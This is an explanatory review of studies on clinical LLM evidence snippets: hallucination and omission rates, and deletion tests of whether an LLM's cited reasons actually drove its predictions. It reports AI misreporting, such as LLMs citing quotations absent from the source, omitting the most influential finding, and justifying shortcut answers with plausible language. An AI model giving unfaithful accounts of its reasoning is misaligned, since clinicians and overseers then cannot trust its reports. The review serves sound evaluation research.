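The radiologists spent only about nine hours reviewing snippets, so the percentages are rough. To save effort, Ahsan and colleagues excluded diagnoses with more than 20 pieces of evidence from the review. All three radiologists rated the same snippets for only one patient. They agreed fairly well on relevance (kappa 0.68), but the paper doesn't report how well they agreed on whether a snippet was hallucinated.

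### Evidence for diseases the patients did not have

Ahsan and colleagues compared single and separate prompts on 40 notes, each paired with a randomly chosen diagnosis that the patient did not have. The single prompt raised false alarms for most notes, and separate prompts raised none.

In some of the wrong answers with the single prompt, the LLM made up the connection between the findings and the disease. For one patient, Mistral-Instruct cited Tylenol, a cool bath, ice packs and a fan as reasons for a risk of pneumocephalus, which is air inside the skull. All of these may well have been in the note, so a reviewer who checked only whether the findings existed could have let the snippet through.

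Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help. An LLM then produced evidence for almost every diagnosis the patients didn't have, including the suggestion that a feeding tube could come out of the body "and into the brain". When the prompt told the LLM to write "N/A" if there was no evidence, it wrote "N/A" most of the time. How much evidence a patient seems to have can thus depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

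Separate prompts gave 40 correct answers out of 40, but with so few answers the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 7%. The system of McInerney and colleagues asks at least 27 yes/no questions per note, or at least 2,700 for a patient with 100 notes. If the right answer were nearly always no, even a 1% false-alarm rate could add 27 unfounded snippets to the pool. The test was also easy, because a patient is usually unlikely to have a randomly chosen disease. In practice, clinicians ask about diseases that the patient might well have.

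### Five false snippets

McInerney and colleagues had four clinicians rate evidence from three versions of their system on 24 intensive care cases. The full version shows LLM-written snippets ranked by their influence on the score. One variant ranks the snippets by the LLM's confidence in its wording instead. The other also ranks by influence but uses sentences copied from the notes. The clinicians rated 37.8% of the full version's evidence useful or very useful, compared with 24.2% and 25.6% for the two variants.

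These figures are averages over four clinicians whose ratings differed a lot. For the list ranked by confidence, one clinician found 5.0% of the snippets useful and another found 50.0%, though the second rated only six. Pooling the ratings gives 20 useful snippets out of 53 for the full version, 10 out of 55 for the confidence ranking and 13 out of 56 for copied sentences. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the full version and copied sentences about one time in ten, so the gap is a fairly weak basis for preferring LLM-written evidence.

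Of the 108 LLM-written snippets, 42 were abstractive. One clinician later compared these with their source notes and judged five of them wholly or partly hallucinated, which is 12% of the abstractive snippets and 5% of all 108.

| Snippet | What the source note supports | Kind of error | Ranked by | Clinician's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient has a bleeding colon lesion" | The patient used to have one | Time | Influence | Useful |
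| "The patient has a history of heart failure" | Heart bypass surgery, in a note that seems to be cut off | Unsupported inference | Influence | Useful |
| "The patient has a history of sepsis" | "R/O" sepsis, meaning "rule out" | Negation or uncertainty | Confidence | Weakly correlated |
| "The patient has a mass in her breast" | A mass in the report's header but not in its body | Negation or uncertainty | Influence | Weakly correlated |
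| "The patient had a brain tumor removed" | A pituitary adenoma | Wording | Influence | Useful |

All five snippets start from something in the note, unlike the history of chemoradiation necrosis. The colon lesion was real, but the LLM described it in the present tense. The scorer receives the age of each note, which doesn't help when a recent note describes an old problem. Newer systems also seem to have trouble with time. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries of MIMIC-III records accurate, and the paper lists events spread over long periods as a remaining weakness.

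Doctors write "R/O sepsis" when they are considering sepsis and want to exclude it. FLAN-T5 presented this possibility as part of the patient's history. The breast mass is less clear. The header of a report often gives the reason for the examination, so the mass may have been a suspicion that the examination did not confirm. The clinician called this snippet only partly hallucinated.

The heart failure snippet came from a question about a low ejection fraction, which means the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Bypass surgery treats narrowed heart arteries, and many patients who need it also have heart failure, so the LLM's guess was reasonable. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict grounding tests wrongly count such clinical inferences as hallucinations. That objection is fair when a doctor is reading a summary and can recognise an inference, but it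 is weaker for a risk score, because "history of heart failure" has the same effect on the score whether a cardiologist diagnosed it or the LLM guessed it.

The brain tumour snippet is arguably true, since a pituitary adenoma is a growth, usually benign, in a gland just below the brain. But clinicians do not normally call it a brain tumour, and a reader would imagine a more serious disease. A model that predicts cancer could also easily respond more strongly to "brain tumor" than to "pituitary adenoma".

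Reviews of other systems found two kinds of error that do not appear in this small sample. The first is a wrong cause. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study with simulated primary care records, an LLM wrote that the doctors had increased a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse, when they had done so because the patient tolerated the lower dose. The second is a wrong detail, such as the side of the body, in a summary that can otherwise be almost entirely correct. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% in summaries of operations to remove clots from brain arteries, and the wrong side accounted for 45% of the hallucinations.

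For four of the five snippets in the table, the clinicians who rated the evidence remembered seeing the same finding when they first read the chart. McInerney and colleagues suspect that some of these findings had been true of the patient at some point, even though the note the LLM used did not say so. If another note documents heart failure, for example, the snippet is true of the patient but attributed to the wrong note. The clinicians, who had spent an average of three minutes on the whole chart, may also have remembered something similar. Having read the chart did not stop them from rating three of these four snippets useful.

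### Does ranking by influence favour false snippets?

Four of the five false snippets came from the list ranked by influence on the score. This is to be expected, because the ranking puts the most extreme evidence first and dropping a qualification usually makes a statement more extreme. "Used to have a bleeding colon lesion" is weaker evidence of cancer than "has a bleeding colon lesion". If the LLM made the opposite mistake and described a current lesion as an old one, the snippet would probably move down the list, where nobody would see it. So even an LLM that overstated and understated equally often could produce a list whose top entries mostly overstate the evidence.

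False snippets can also make the ranking look better than it is, because the clinicians rated usefulness before anyone checked the snippets against the notes. Three of the 20 snippets rated useful from the full version were wholly or partly hallucinated. Without them, 17 of 53 (32%) were useful.

The counts are far too small to show that the ranking is at fault. Five tosses of a fair coin split four to one or worse more than a third of the time. The list ranked by confidence is also not a neutral comparison. Ahsan and colleagues found that LLMs tend to be less confident when they hallucinate, so ranking by confidence probably moves false snippets down the list, which could explain the entire difference between the lists. An LLM may well also be more confident when it copies text than when it composes it, in which case the list ranked by confidence had fewer abstractive snippets to check.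 McInerney and colleagues do not report how the 42 abstractive snippets were divided between the lists.

A better test would be to check a random sample of all the snippets, including those no clinician saw, and compare the log-odds terms of the true and false ones. The model already computes these terms, so most of the extra work would be the clinicians' reading.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

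*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review by clinicians. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Fifty doctors helped check the notes. Two clinicians compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

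Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated. The reviewers classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, 30% were negations that contradicted the consultation, 17% were errors of context, and 10% were errors about causes. These proportions suggest that errors like the colon lesion and the "R/O" sepsis are not limited to one old LLM.

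In one of the 18 set-ups, GPT-4 first extracted short facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them. This produced 25 major hallucinations and 29 minor ones, compared with 4 and 5 for a set-up that used a structured prompt and no extraction step. It also roughly doubled the number of major omissions, and it accounted for more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. Systems that write snippets also start by breaking the record into short statements. Their task is different enough that the same thing might not happen, but the result is a reason not to assume that short, separate facts are reliable.

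The 1.47% may be too optimistic an estimate for a risk display, because a transcript of one consultation has no outdated notes, text copied from last year or conflicting reports from different departments. Most of the team also worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts. However, the GPT-4 version tested dates from June 2023, and a current LLM might do better.

A 2026 pilot at Stanford used a more recent LLM on patients' actual records. Doctors received draft hospital summaries that they were free to ignore (Stanford University, 2026). The medical news service epocrates reports that the tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked its own drafts for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. In feedback on 100 summaries, doctors reported hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds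 safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. They judged that most of the summaries could not have caused harm even if left unedited.

The 2% is encouraging, but it can't be compared with the 5% from McInerney and colleagues. The doctors counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations. Many statements that a doctor would call inaccurate, such as the sepsis snippet, would count as hallucinated here because the note does not support them. The doctors also reported what they noticed while working, which is less thorough than two reviewers checking every sentence.

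*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) also relied on comments from users. Ten physicians at UC San Diego commented on 147 summaries from a tool built into the hospital's record system. They reported hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times and missing information 46 times. In one case the cardiologist's note described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" and the summary described it as moderate. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only a few notes at once, so its results, especially the omissions, are weak evidence about current LLMs.

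Better LLMs probably hallucinate less, but few studies measure this well. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had counted hallucinations. In one of them, GPT-4 invented 3 results while extracting dementia test scores from notes, and LLaMA-2 invented 27. However, the researchers had made the answer key by correcting GPT-4's output, which gave GPT-4 an advantage.

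### Rates per sentence, per snippet and per patient

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Much of this spread comes from what the researchers counted. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, published in 2025, reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination. This looks almost 30 times worse than the result of Asgari and colleagues, but one figure is per summary and the other is per sentence. The notes in the Asgari study had about 29 sentences each. If a proportion $p$ of sentences is false and the errors are independent, the chance that a text of $n$ sentences contains at least one false sentence is

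$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.0147 and $n$ = 29, this is 35%. On the same scale, then, the two studies are quite close.

The same calculation works for a list of snippets. The table shows the chance that a patient's list contains at least one false snippet.

| Share of snippets that are false | 3 snippets | 10 snippets | 30 snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 4% | 14% | 36% |
| 4.9% | 14% | 39% | 78% |
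| 9.4% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because a confusing record can cause several at once and clinicians copy text from one note to the next. Clustering makes a patient less likely to have at least one false snippet than the table shows, but affected patients have more of them. In the study by McInerney and colleagues, 5% of the snippets were false. There were five false snippets across 39 lists, so at most 13% of the lists contained one.

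A clinician deciding whether to trust a display would care most about the rate of false snippets per displayed list. The rate across the whole pool of snippets matters most for the score itself. If a model averages 100 snippets for each patient and 5% are false, nearly every patient's score will include some false evidence. The effect will often be small because most snippets have little influence, but the rate per snippet does not measure how much the false ones moved the score.

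Hallucination rates also depend on which documents the reviewers treat as the source. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) applied the same hallucination test to 100 summaries written by doctors and found unsupported statements in those too. The reviewers compared each summary with only one section of the record, so the doctors may have known these facts from elsewhere. Ahsan and colleagues and McInerney and colleagues likewise compared each snippet with only the note the LLM used to write it. This is the right test of grounding, but it can count true statements about the patient as hallucinations.

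Studies that compare LLMs with physicians on such errors have mixed results. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which covers 100 hospital stays, found that the LLM's summaries were more likely than the physicians' to contain errors, though the errors had little potential for harm. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a blinded comparison from 2026, found that evaluators rated an LLM's one-line summaries more accurate and complete than those of physicians. This second result is encouraging for snippets, which are about as long as a one-line summary. But the writer of a summary chooses what matters most about the patient, whereas an LLM that writes snippets has to look for evidence of a disease that someone else has named, which could make it more likely to overstate a finding.

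### Omissions

In nearly all of these reviews, the LLMs left things out more often than they made things up. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers classed only 16.7% of these omissions as major, against 44% of the hallucinations, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. The Stanford team regards omissions as the biggest remaining obstacle, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

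Ahsan and colleagues directly measured how often snippets missed evidence. Radiologists marked 200 notes that contained evidence for a diagnosis the patient later received. FLAN-T5 recognised 70.0% of these notes, Mistral-Instruct 58.2%, and the older search method 80.4%. Missing a note does not always mean missing the finding, since the same fact often appears in several notes. Still, Mistral-Instruct hallucinated about half as often as FLAN-T5 but overlooked more evidence. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* describes the same trade-off in summaries of intensive care records. Only GPT-4 hallucinated, four times, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 stated fewer facts and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. A low hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the LLM left out.

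In a system that computes the score from the snippets, an omission changes the score. Suppose Mr Dunn, the invented patient whose false choking snippet raised his pneumonia risk, really had choked, and the LLM overlooked the line in the nursing note. His estimated risk would be 10.0% instead of 15.5%, but a clinician who checked the remaining snippets against the notes would find them all true. In a system that computes the score first, the omission does not change the score, but it gives the clinician an incomplete account of the patient.

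The prompts can cause omissions. Ahsan and colleagues asked the LLMs why a patient might have a disease, but never for evidence against it. In one case the suspected diagnosis was demyelination, but a pathology report in the record pointed to a glioma, a type of brain tumour that can look similar on a scan. The radiologist preferred the older search method here because the sentences it copied included the pathology results, which helped rule out demyelination. Showing only supporting evidence can make any suspected diagnosis look better supported than it is, even if every snippet is grounded in the notes.

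Omissions are also much harder for a clinician to catch. A link to the source note lets a doctor check a displayed snippet in seconds, but finding a missing one means reading the rest of the record, which the snippets were supposed to spare clinicians from doing. A partial remedy would be to run the older search method alongside the LLM and show any closely matching sentences from notes where the LLM had found nothing. This would give clinicians more to read, because the search method returned the 20 best matches whether or not they were relevant.

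## Experiments that remove the cited evidence to see whether the prediction changes

Clinicians can find false snippets by comparing them with the notes, but this doesn't show whether a true snippet affected the score. In an additive model, the log-odds terms show its exact effect. For other models, researchers usually delete the cited evidence and rerun the model to see whether the prediction changes. The results are easy to misread because medical findings overlap and an LLM may give a different answer when rerun on the same input.

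### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $f(x)$ be the risk that a model predicts from a note $x$, and let $r$ be the text that the explanation cites. Researchers can delete $r$ and keep the rest of the note, written $x \setminus r$, or they can keep only $r$. This gives two measures:

$$\text{comp}(r) = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{suff}(r) = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction drops without the cited text. Sufficiency is how far it drops when the model receives only the cited text. Faithful evidence should have high comprehensiveness and sufficiency near zero. Sufficiency is confusing because its name suggests that higher is better, and some papers reverse the scale so that it is.

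Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.62 for an invented patient.

| What the model receives | Predicted risk | Drop from 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| The full note | 0.62 | |
| The note without the cited text | 0.30 | 0.32 (comprehensiveness) |
| The cited text alone | 0.55 | 0.07 (sufficiency) |
| The note without random text of the same length | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Deleting the cited text lowers the predicted risk by 0.32, or about half, and the cited text alone nearly reproduces the prediction. Deleting random text has almost no effect, so the drop isn't just a reaction to a shorter note.

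This comparison matters because irrelevant details often change LLMs' outputs. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) reports 44,000 simulations in which LLMs produced hospitalisation risk scores. Adding clinically insignificant details shifted the scores in nearly all settings.

After removing the cited evidence, researchers need to run the model again on the edited text. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) examines a shortcut that instead calculates deletion scores from stored probabilities. On the rank-based scores, a model with a randomised final stage did about as well as the trained one, so the shortcut cannot show whether evidence drives a prediction.

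Deleting a finding from a note makes it unknown instead of reversing it, as Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) point out in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*. For example, removing "no chest pain" leaves the model without information about whether the patient has chest pain. A deletion test therefore measures the effect of losing information, which may be smaller than the effect of the opposite finding.

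### Trial protocols with quoted evidence

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) applied these measures to the protocols of 250 clinical trials, the plans that researchers register before a trial starts. Two LLMs, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, predicted whether each trial would finish or stop early and cited up to five pieces of evidence, quoted word for word. Shen deleted the quoted passages and asked for a new prediction, then did the same with a similar number of random passages of similar length.

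For comparison, Shen ran the test on a probe he designed, which works like the additive models described earlier. It uses a sparse autoencoder to detect named concepts in the protocol, such as "specific tumor stage or grade criteria", and adds up their learned weights. Its explanation lists the five largest contributions and the passage where each concept is most active.

| Predicting whether a trial finishes | Probe | deepseek-v4-flash | GPT-5.6-terra |
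|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after deleting cited passages | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.109 |
| Average change after deleting random passages | 0.051 | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| Predictions that stayed exactly the same without the cited passages | 0% | 37% | 14% |
| Changes in the expected direction | 79% | 73% | 74% |

Deleting the cited passages changed the LLMs' predictions only somewhat more than deleting random ones. The change was 1.4 times as large for deepseek and 1.2 times as large for GPT-5.6-terra, compared with 2.6 times for the probe. In a second task, estimating the number of participants, all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9. There, 76% of the probe's changes went in the expected direction, compared with 71% and 68% for the LLMs.

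The shares in the last row count only protocols where the prediction changed. Across all 250 protocols, deepseek's prediction moved as expected for about 46% and GPT-5.6-terra's for about 63%, so the gap to the probe's 79% is much larger. Rounding probably explains some of this, because deepseek used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of five percentage points, which could hide small shifts.

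Even the probe, whose list of contributions is exact, scored only 79%. The five concepts it lists account for only 38% of the total weight in a protocol on average, and 42% of them are also active in passages that Shen did not delete. A deleted passage may also contain other concepts that push the prediction the opposite way. A correct explanation can therefore fail a deletion test, so the LLMs' 74% does not mean that a quarter of their explanations were wrong. However, it isn't strong evidence that the explanations were right, because chance would give about 50%.

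Between 16% and 19% of the LLMs' quotations could not be found in the protocol, even allowing for small differences in wording. The removal test cannot be used on hallucinated evidence, because there is no source passage to delete.

Each trial protocol is a single text written for a register, and Shen cut it at 3,000 characters. A patient's record contains many notes, so a finding deleted from one would often remain as a copy in another. The LLMs also predicted poorly. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on trials that finished and on trials that stopped early) was 61% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations of more accurate predictions might do better on the test.

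### Removing one concept at a time

The 23.3% that Bolla and colleagues reported for medical exam questions comes from a stricter test. They counted a cited concept as causal only if the LLM chose a different one of the five answer options without it. The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts that pass:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changed the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

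The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that LLMs often reach the right answer through a shortcut, then justify it with plausible clinical language. This explanation may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

An LLM might diagnose pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of four findings: fever, cough, crackling sounds in the lungs and a shadow on the X-ray. If a patient has all four and the LLM cites them all, removing any one leaves three, and the diagnosis stays the same. The score is then zero, although the LLM used every finding and reported its reasons accurately. Removing all four together would change the diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues accept that redundant clues can remain after a deletion and recommend removing several concepts at once in future work.

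Counting only changed answers also hides large effects. Liao and colleagues tested cases in which the patient had a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Removing the family history reduced one LLM's margin for that diagnosis over its closest rival by 9.50 on a log-probability scale, but the diagnosis still ranked first. Another LLM's margin fell by only 6.13, yet its answer changed. The Causal Faithfulness Score would count the family history as causal for the second LLM but unused for the first, where the effect was larger.

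It is also unclear what the researchers removed when an LLM cited a concept that the question doesn't mention. In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cites five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism (an underactive parathyroid gland). The LLM inferred these two, since the case as printed mentions neither. The researchers count both as causal but don't explain how they removed them. If they left the question unchanged, the new answer was random variation. If they removed the answer option "Low PTH", which describes the same gland problem, the LLM had to choose something else. Without these two concepts, the score for this example falls from three out of five to one out of three.

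Random variation in the LLMs' answers could affect the whole study. Bolla and colleagues asked each unedited question ten times to measure consistency, but they do not describe using repeated answers as a control for the deletion test. Their figures allow a rough comparison between the two.

| LLM | Answers that changed after a deletion | Repeat answers that differed with no deletion |
|---|---|---|
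| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 8% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |

The comparison assumes that the LLMs' answers varied as much in the deletion test as in the repeated runs, and that the first answer was usually the LLM's most common one. On that basis, random variation could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's changes and about half of the changes overall. (The six averages in the middle column come to 25%, slightly above the paper's 23.3%, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

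Redundancy makes the 23.3% too low and random variation makes it too high, so it is a poor estimate of how many of the cited concepts the LLMs used. Both could also explain the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Easy questions often contain several clues that are each sufficient, so deleting one changes little. On hard questions, an LLM that is unsure tends to be wrong and to change its answer more often, whatever the researchers remove. When MedGemma's answers were least consistent, 90% of deletions changed them. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues more generally that tests of faithfulness should allow for this randomness instead of relying on single runs.

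### How much medical evidence overlaps

Liao and colleagues measured how much researchers miss by testing findings one at a time. They gave five open-weight LLMs 500 structured diagnostic cases, showing every possible combination of eight findings from each case, so that they could calculate effects that appear only when two or three findings occur together. Testing findings one at a time captured 18.0% of the total strength of the effects involving up to three findings.

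Five medical reviewers then judged 130 of these effects and found 11 invalid. In one, "no recent travel" made Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, seem more likely. Testing single findings detected none of the 11, and testing pairs detected four. The comparison is somewhat biased towards larger combinations, because the reviewers' cases came from the search that used them. Even so, an LLM's mistakes can depend on combinations that testing findings one at a time won't reveal.

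*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes CEDAR, a system that cites features and values from a child's chart. On 110 records, the cited evidence alone nearly reproduced the predictions, with a sufficiency of 0.95, where higher is better. Removing that evidence changed them little, with a comprehensiveness of only 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1. The paper concludes that the predictions rest on many clues that support one another and that no single citation is decisive.

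This is plausible, but CEDAR cited about 28 features per record, and high sufficiency is much easier to achieve with 28 features than with four. The better evidence is that the cited features contributed more to the prediction than an arbitrary set of the same size. Even this result doesn't transfer directly to snippets, because copying a value from a chart is much easier than condensing a note into a sentence.

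Low comprehensiveness can occur even when people choose the evidence. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) tested human explanations for identifying, from a report, the organ where a patient's cancer started. Their comprehensiveness was lower than in published work on non-clinical text. Because no model was describing its own reasoning, unfaithful self-explanation cannot be the cause. The rest of the report probably often indicated the organ as well.

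### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Deleting only the cited evidence cannot reveal information that influenced the prediction but was missing from the explanation. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested both cited and uncited concepts on 30 medical exam questions. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote edited versions, in each of which a reader could no longer determine one of the concepts. The LLM under test then answered the original and each edited version 50 times, which reduces the effect of random variation.

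Each concept received two numbers. Its causal effect, CE, was how far the distribution of answers shifted when the information was missing. Its explanation-implied effect, EE, was how often the LLM's explanations presented it as an influence. Faithfulness was the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question:

$$F = \text{corr}(\text{CE}, \text{EE})$$

A score of 1 means that the LLM mentions concepts in proportion to their effects. The average scores were all well below 1, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only 30 questions, the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the ranking is unreliable. These LLMs are also from 2024 or earlier.

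One question concerned a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food and fluids in hospital. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect, 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and 96% mentioned her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10. A risk display with the same flaw would list true, moderately relevant snippets but omit the most influential finding.

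Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, because it edits one concept at a time. If the question gives a patient's low blood pressure and also says she is "in shock", removing the blood pressure may have little effect on the answer. GPT-4o also made some errors when it rewrote the questions.

### Whether explanations help predict the next case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if an LLM predicts heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

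They tested 18 LLMs on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Three were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), and the others covered topics such as income and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other LLMs saw the first case and the tested LLM's answer, and predicted its answer to the second case, once with its explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

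$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Explanations produced gains for all 18 LLMs, ranging from 11% to 37%. The diabetes dataset had the highest average gain, 42.8%. Random variation in the LLMs' answers limits the possible gain. Mayne and colleagues checked this limit for two LLMs and found it was 78% for one and 91% for the other, far above the measured gains of about 35%.

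When Mayne and colleagues replaced the predicting LLM's explanation with one from a different family's LLM that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, or about a tenth of its size. They take this drop as evidence that LLMs have some knowledge of their own reasoning. That seems fair, but most of the gain could come from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

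Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting LLMs got the next case wrong after reading them. For a clinical display, this rate matters as much as the average gain, because a clinician cannot easily tell which explanations are misleading.

These results are compatible with those of Matton and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. An explanation can help predict how an LLM treats patients in general and still omit what mattered most for a particular patient. Mayne and colleagues criticise single-concept edits as too small to reveal how findings combine, and report that Matton's method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer cases. Their own comparison cases are realistic because they come from the datasets, but they can differ in two features at once, which makes them less useful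 for establishing whether a particular snippet changed a particular score. The medical cases were also short descriptions built from tables rather than from clinical notes.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and LLMs predict a model's answers, but the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the comparison cases. The explanations also made people more confident.

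Asking an LLM what would have changed its prediction is not a reliable substitute for the experiment. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that the changes LLMs name usually reverse the prediction but are far larger than necessary. For example, an LLM might state that a blood pressure of 110 would have meant low risk when 135 would have been enough. The statement is true, but it makes the patient seem further from the threshold than they are.

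### Deleting a snippet or editing the note

When a system computes the risk score from LLM-written snippets, researchers can delete evidence from either the snippets or the note. In the system of McInerney and colleagues, deleting a snippet tests only the scorer, and the scorer's formula already gives the result. To test the whole path from note to score, researchers would have to edit the note, have the LLM rewrite the snippets and recompute the risk.

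The two tests can give very different results. Suppose Mr Dunn, the invented patient with a 15.5% risk of pneumonia, really did choke, and a nursing note records it. Deleting the choking snippet lowers his risk to 10.0%. Suppose instead that the line about choking is deleted from the nursing note. The same note mentions that he coughs during meals, which the LLM had not used because it writes at most one snippet per question. Now it writes "Coughs during meals". If that snippet has a log-odds term of 1.6 instead of 2.0, his risk falls only to 14.2%. The score therefore depended much more on the choking snippet than on the line in the note.

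Editing the note can also expose problems in the LLM's reading of it.

| Snippet after the edit | Risk score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Changes | The finding came from the deleted text and affected the score |
| Gone | Barely changes | The finding had little influence, or another snippet took its place |
| Still there | Barely changes | The LLM took the claim from other text or made it up |
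| Still there | Changes | The deleted text also affected other snippets |

The third outcome is especially useful because it exposes a hallucination, which deleting the snippet itself cannot do. If the LLM still writes that Mr Dunn choked after someone has removed every passage that could support it, the snippet is a hallucination.

No published study appears to have done the full test on patients' notes, although several have done parts of it. When Narain and colleagues corrected a false report of a cardiac arrest, they changed the LLM's answer but not the note. *TRIAGE* tests the step from record to explanation. It erases half of the input, has the LLM write a new explanation, and has a second LLM score how completely the earlier statements have disappeared. The second LLM is not told which sentences the erasure targeted. However, the input is a series of medical measurements over time,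 not notes.

The closest experiment on real notes adds text instead of removing it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) used notes from MIMIC-III. An LLM rephrased a passage without changing its meaning, then made a second version of the rephrased passage that differed only in mentioning an unconfirmed diagnosis found nowhere in the record. Another LLM read the notes with each version and summarised the patient's hospital stay.

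The main LLM tested included the new diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant. The LLM nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than stating it as confirmed. This is better than FLAN-T5, which turned "R/O sepsis" into a history of sepsis. The usual measures of summary quality did not detect the added diagnoses.

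A clinician on the team judged that only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses were unsupported, so some of the edits were more reasonable than Liu and colleagues had intended. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The study has no risk score, so it can't show how much such an edit would change one. It does show that researchers can't assume an edit to a note will reach the text an LLM writes from it.

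The full test would not need much computation in a system like that of McInerney and colleagues, because the LLM reads each note separately. After an edit, it would answer its 27 or more yes/no questions again for that note alone, and the scorer would then recompute the risk. Researchers would also need repeated runs on the unedited note to measure random variation, and a neutral edit like the one Liu and colleagues used. They would have to delete copies of the finding from other notes, because a finding that the record repeats many times could otherwise appear to have no influence.

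## Studies in which the score is fixed first and the LLM writes the reasons

When a system computes the risk score first, it gives the LLM the patient's data and the score, such as a 62% risk of death. The LLM must explain the score but does not have to judge whether it is right. Most hospital records contain some findings that fit a high risk and others that fit a low one, so an LLM can usually write something true in support of either.

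Unless the designers tell the LLM how the predictor reached its score, the LLM also has to guess from general medical knowledge which findings mattered. The guess will often be right, because a good predictor uses many of the findings that textbooks list. It will be wrong when the predictor has learned an odd association, such as the one between Ward 7 and pneumonia in Mrs Hale's case, and that is when a clinician most needs to know what produced the score.

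*Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023) describes an early test in which an LLM explained how patients' complaints fitted a given diagnosis. A medically trained member of the team reviewed 40 explanations that at least two medical experts had marked as incorrect. The LLM had invented symptoms in some and connections between symptoms and conditions in others. The reviewer found substantially more errors than the experts had. The paper also counts the LLM's refusals to explain as errors. But refusing is the right response when a diagnosis doesn't fit the complaints, and penalising refusals favours LLMs that justify any diagnosis they are given.

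### Comparing an LLM's reasons with SHAP

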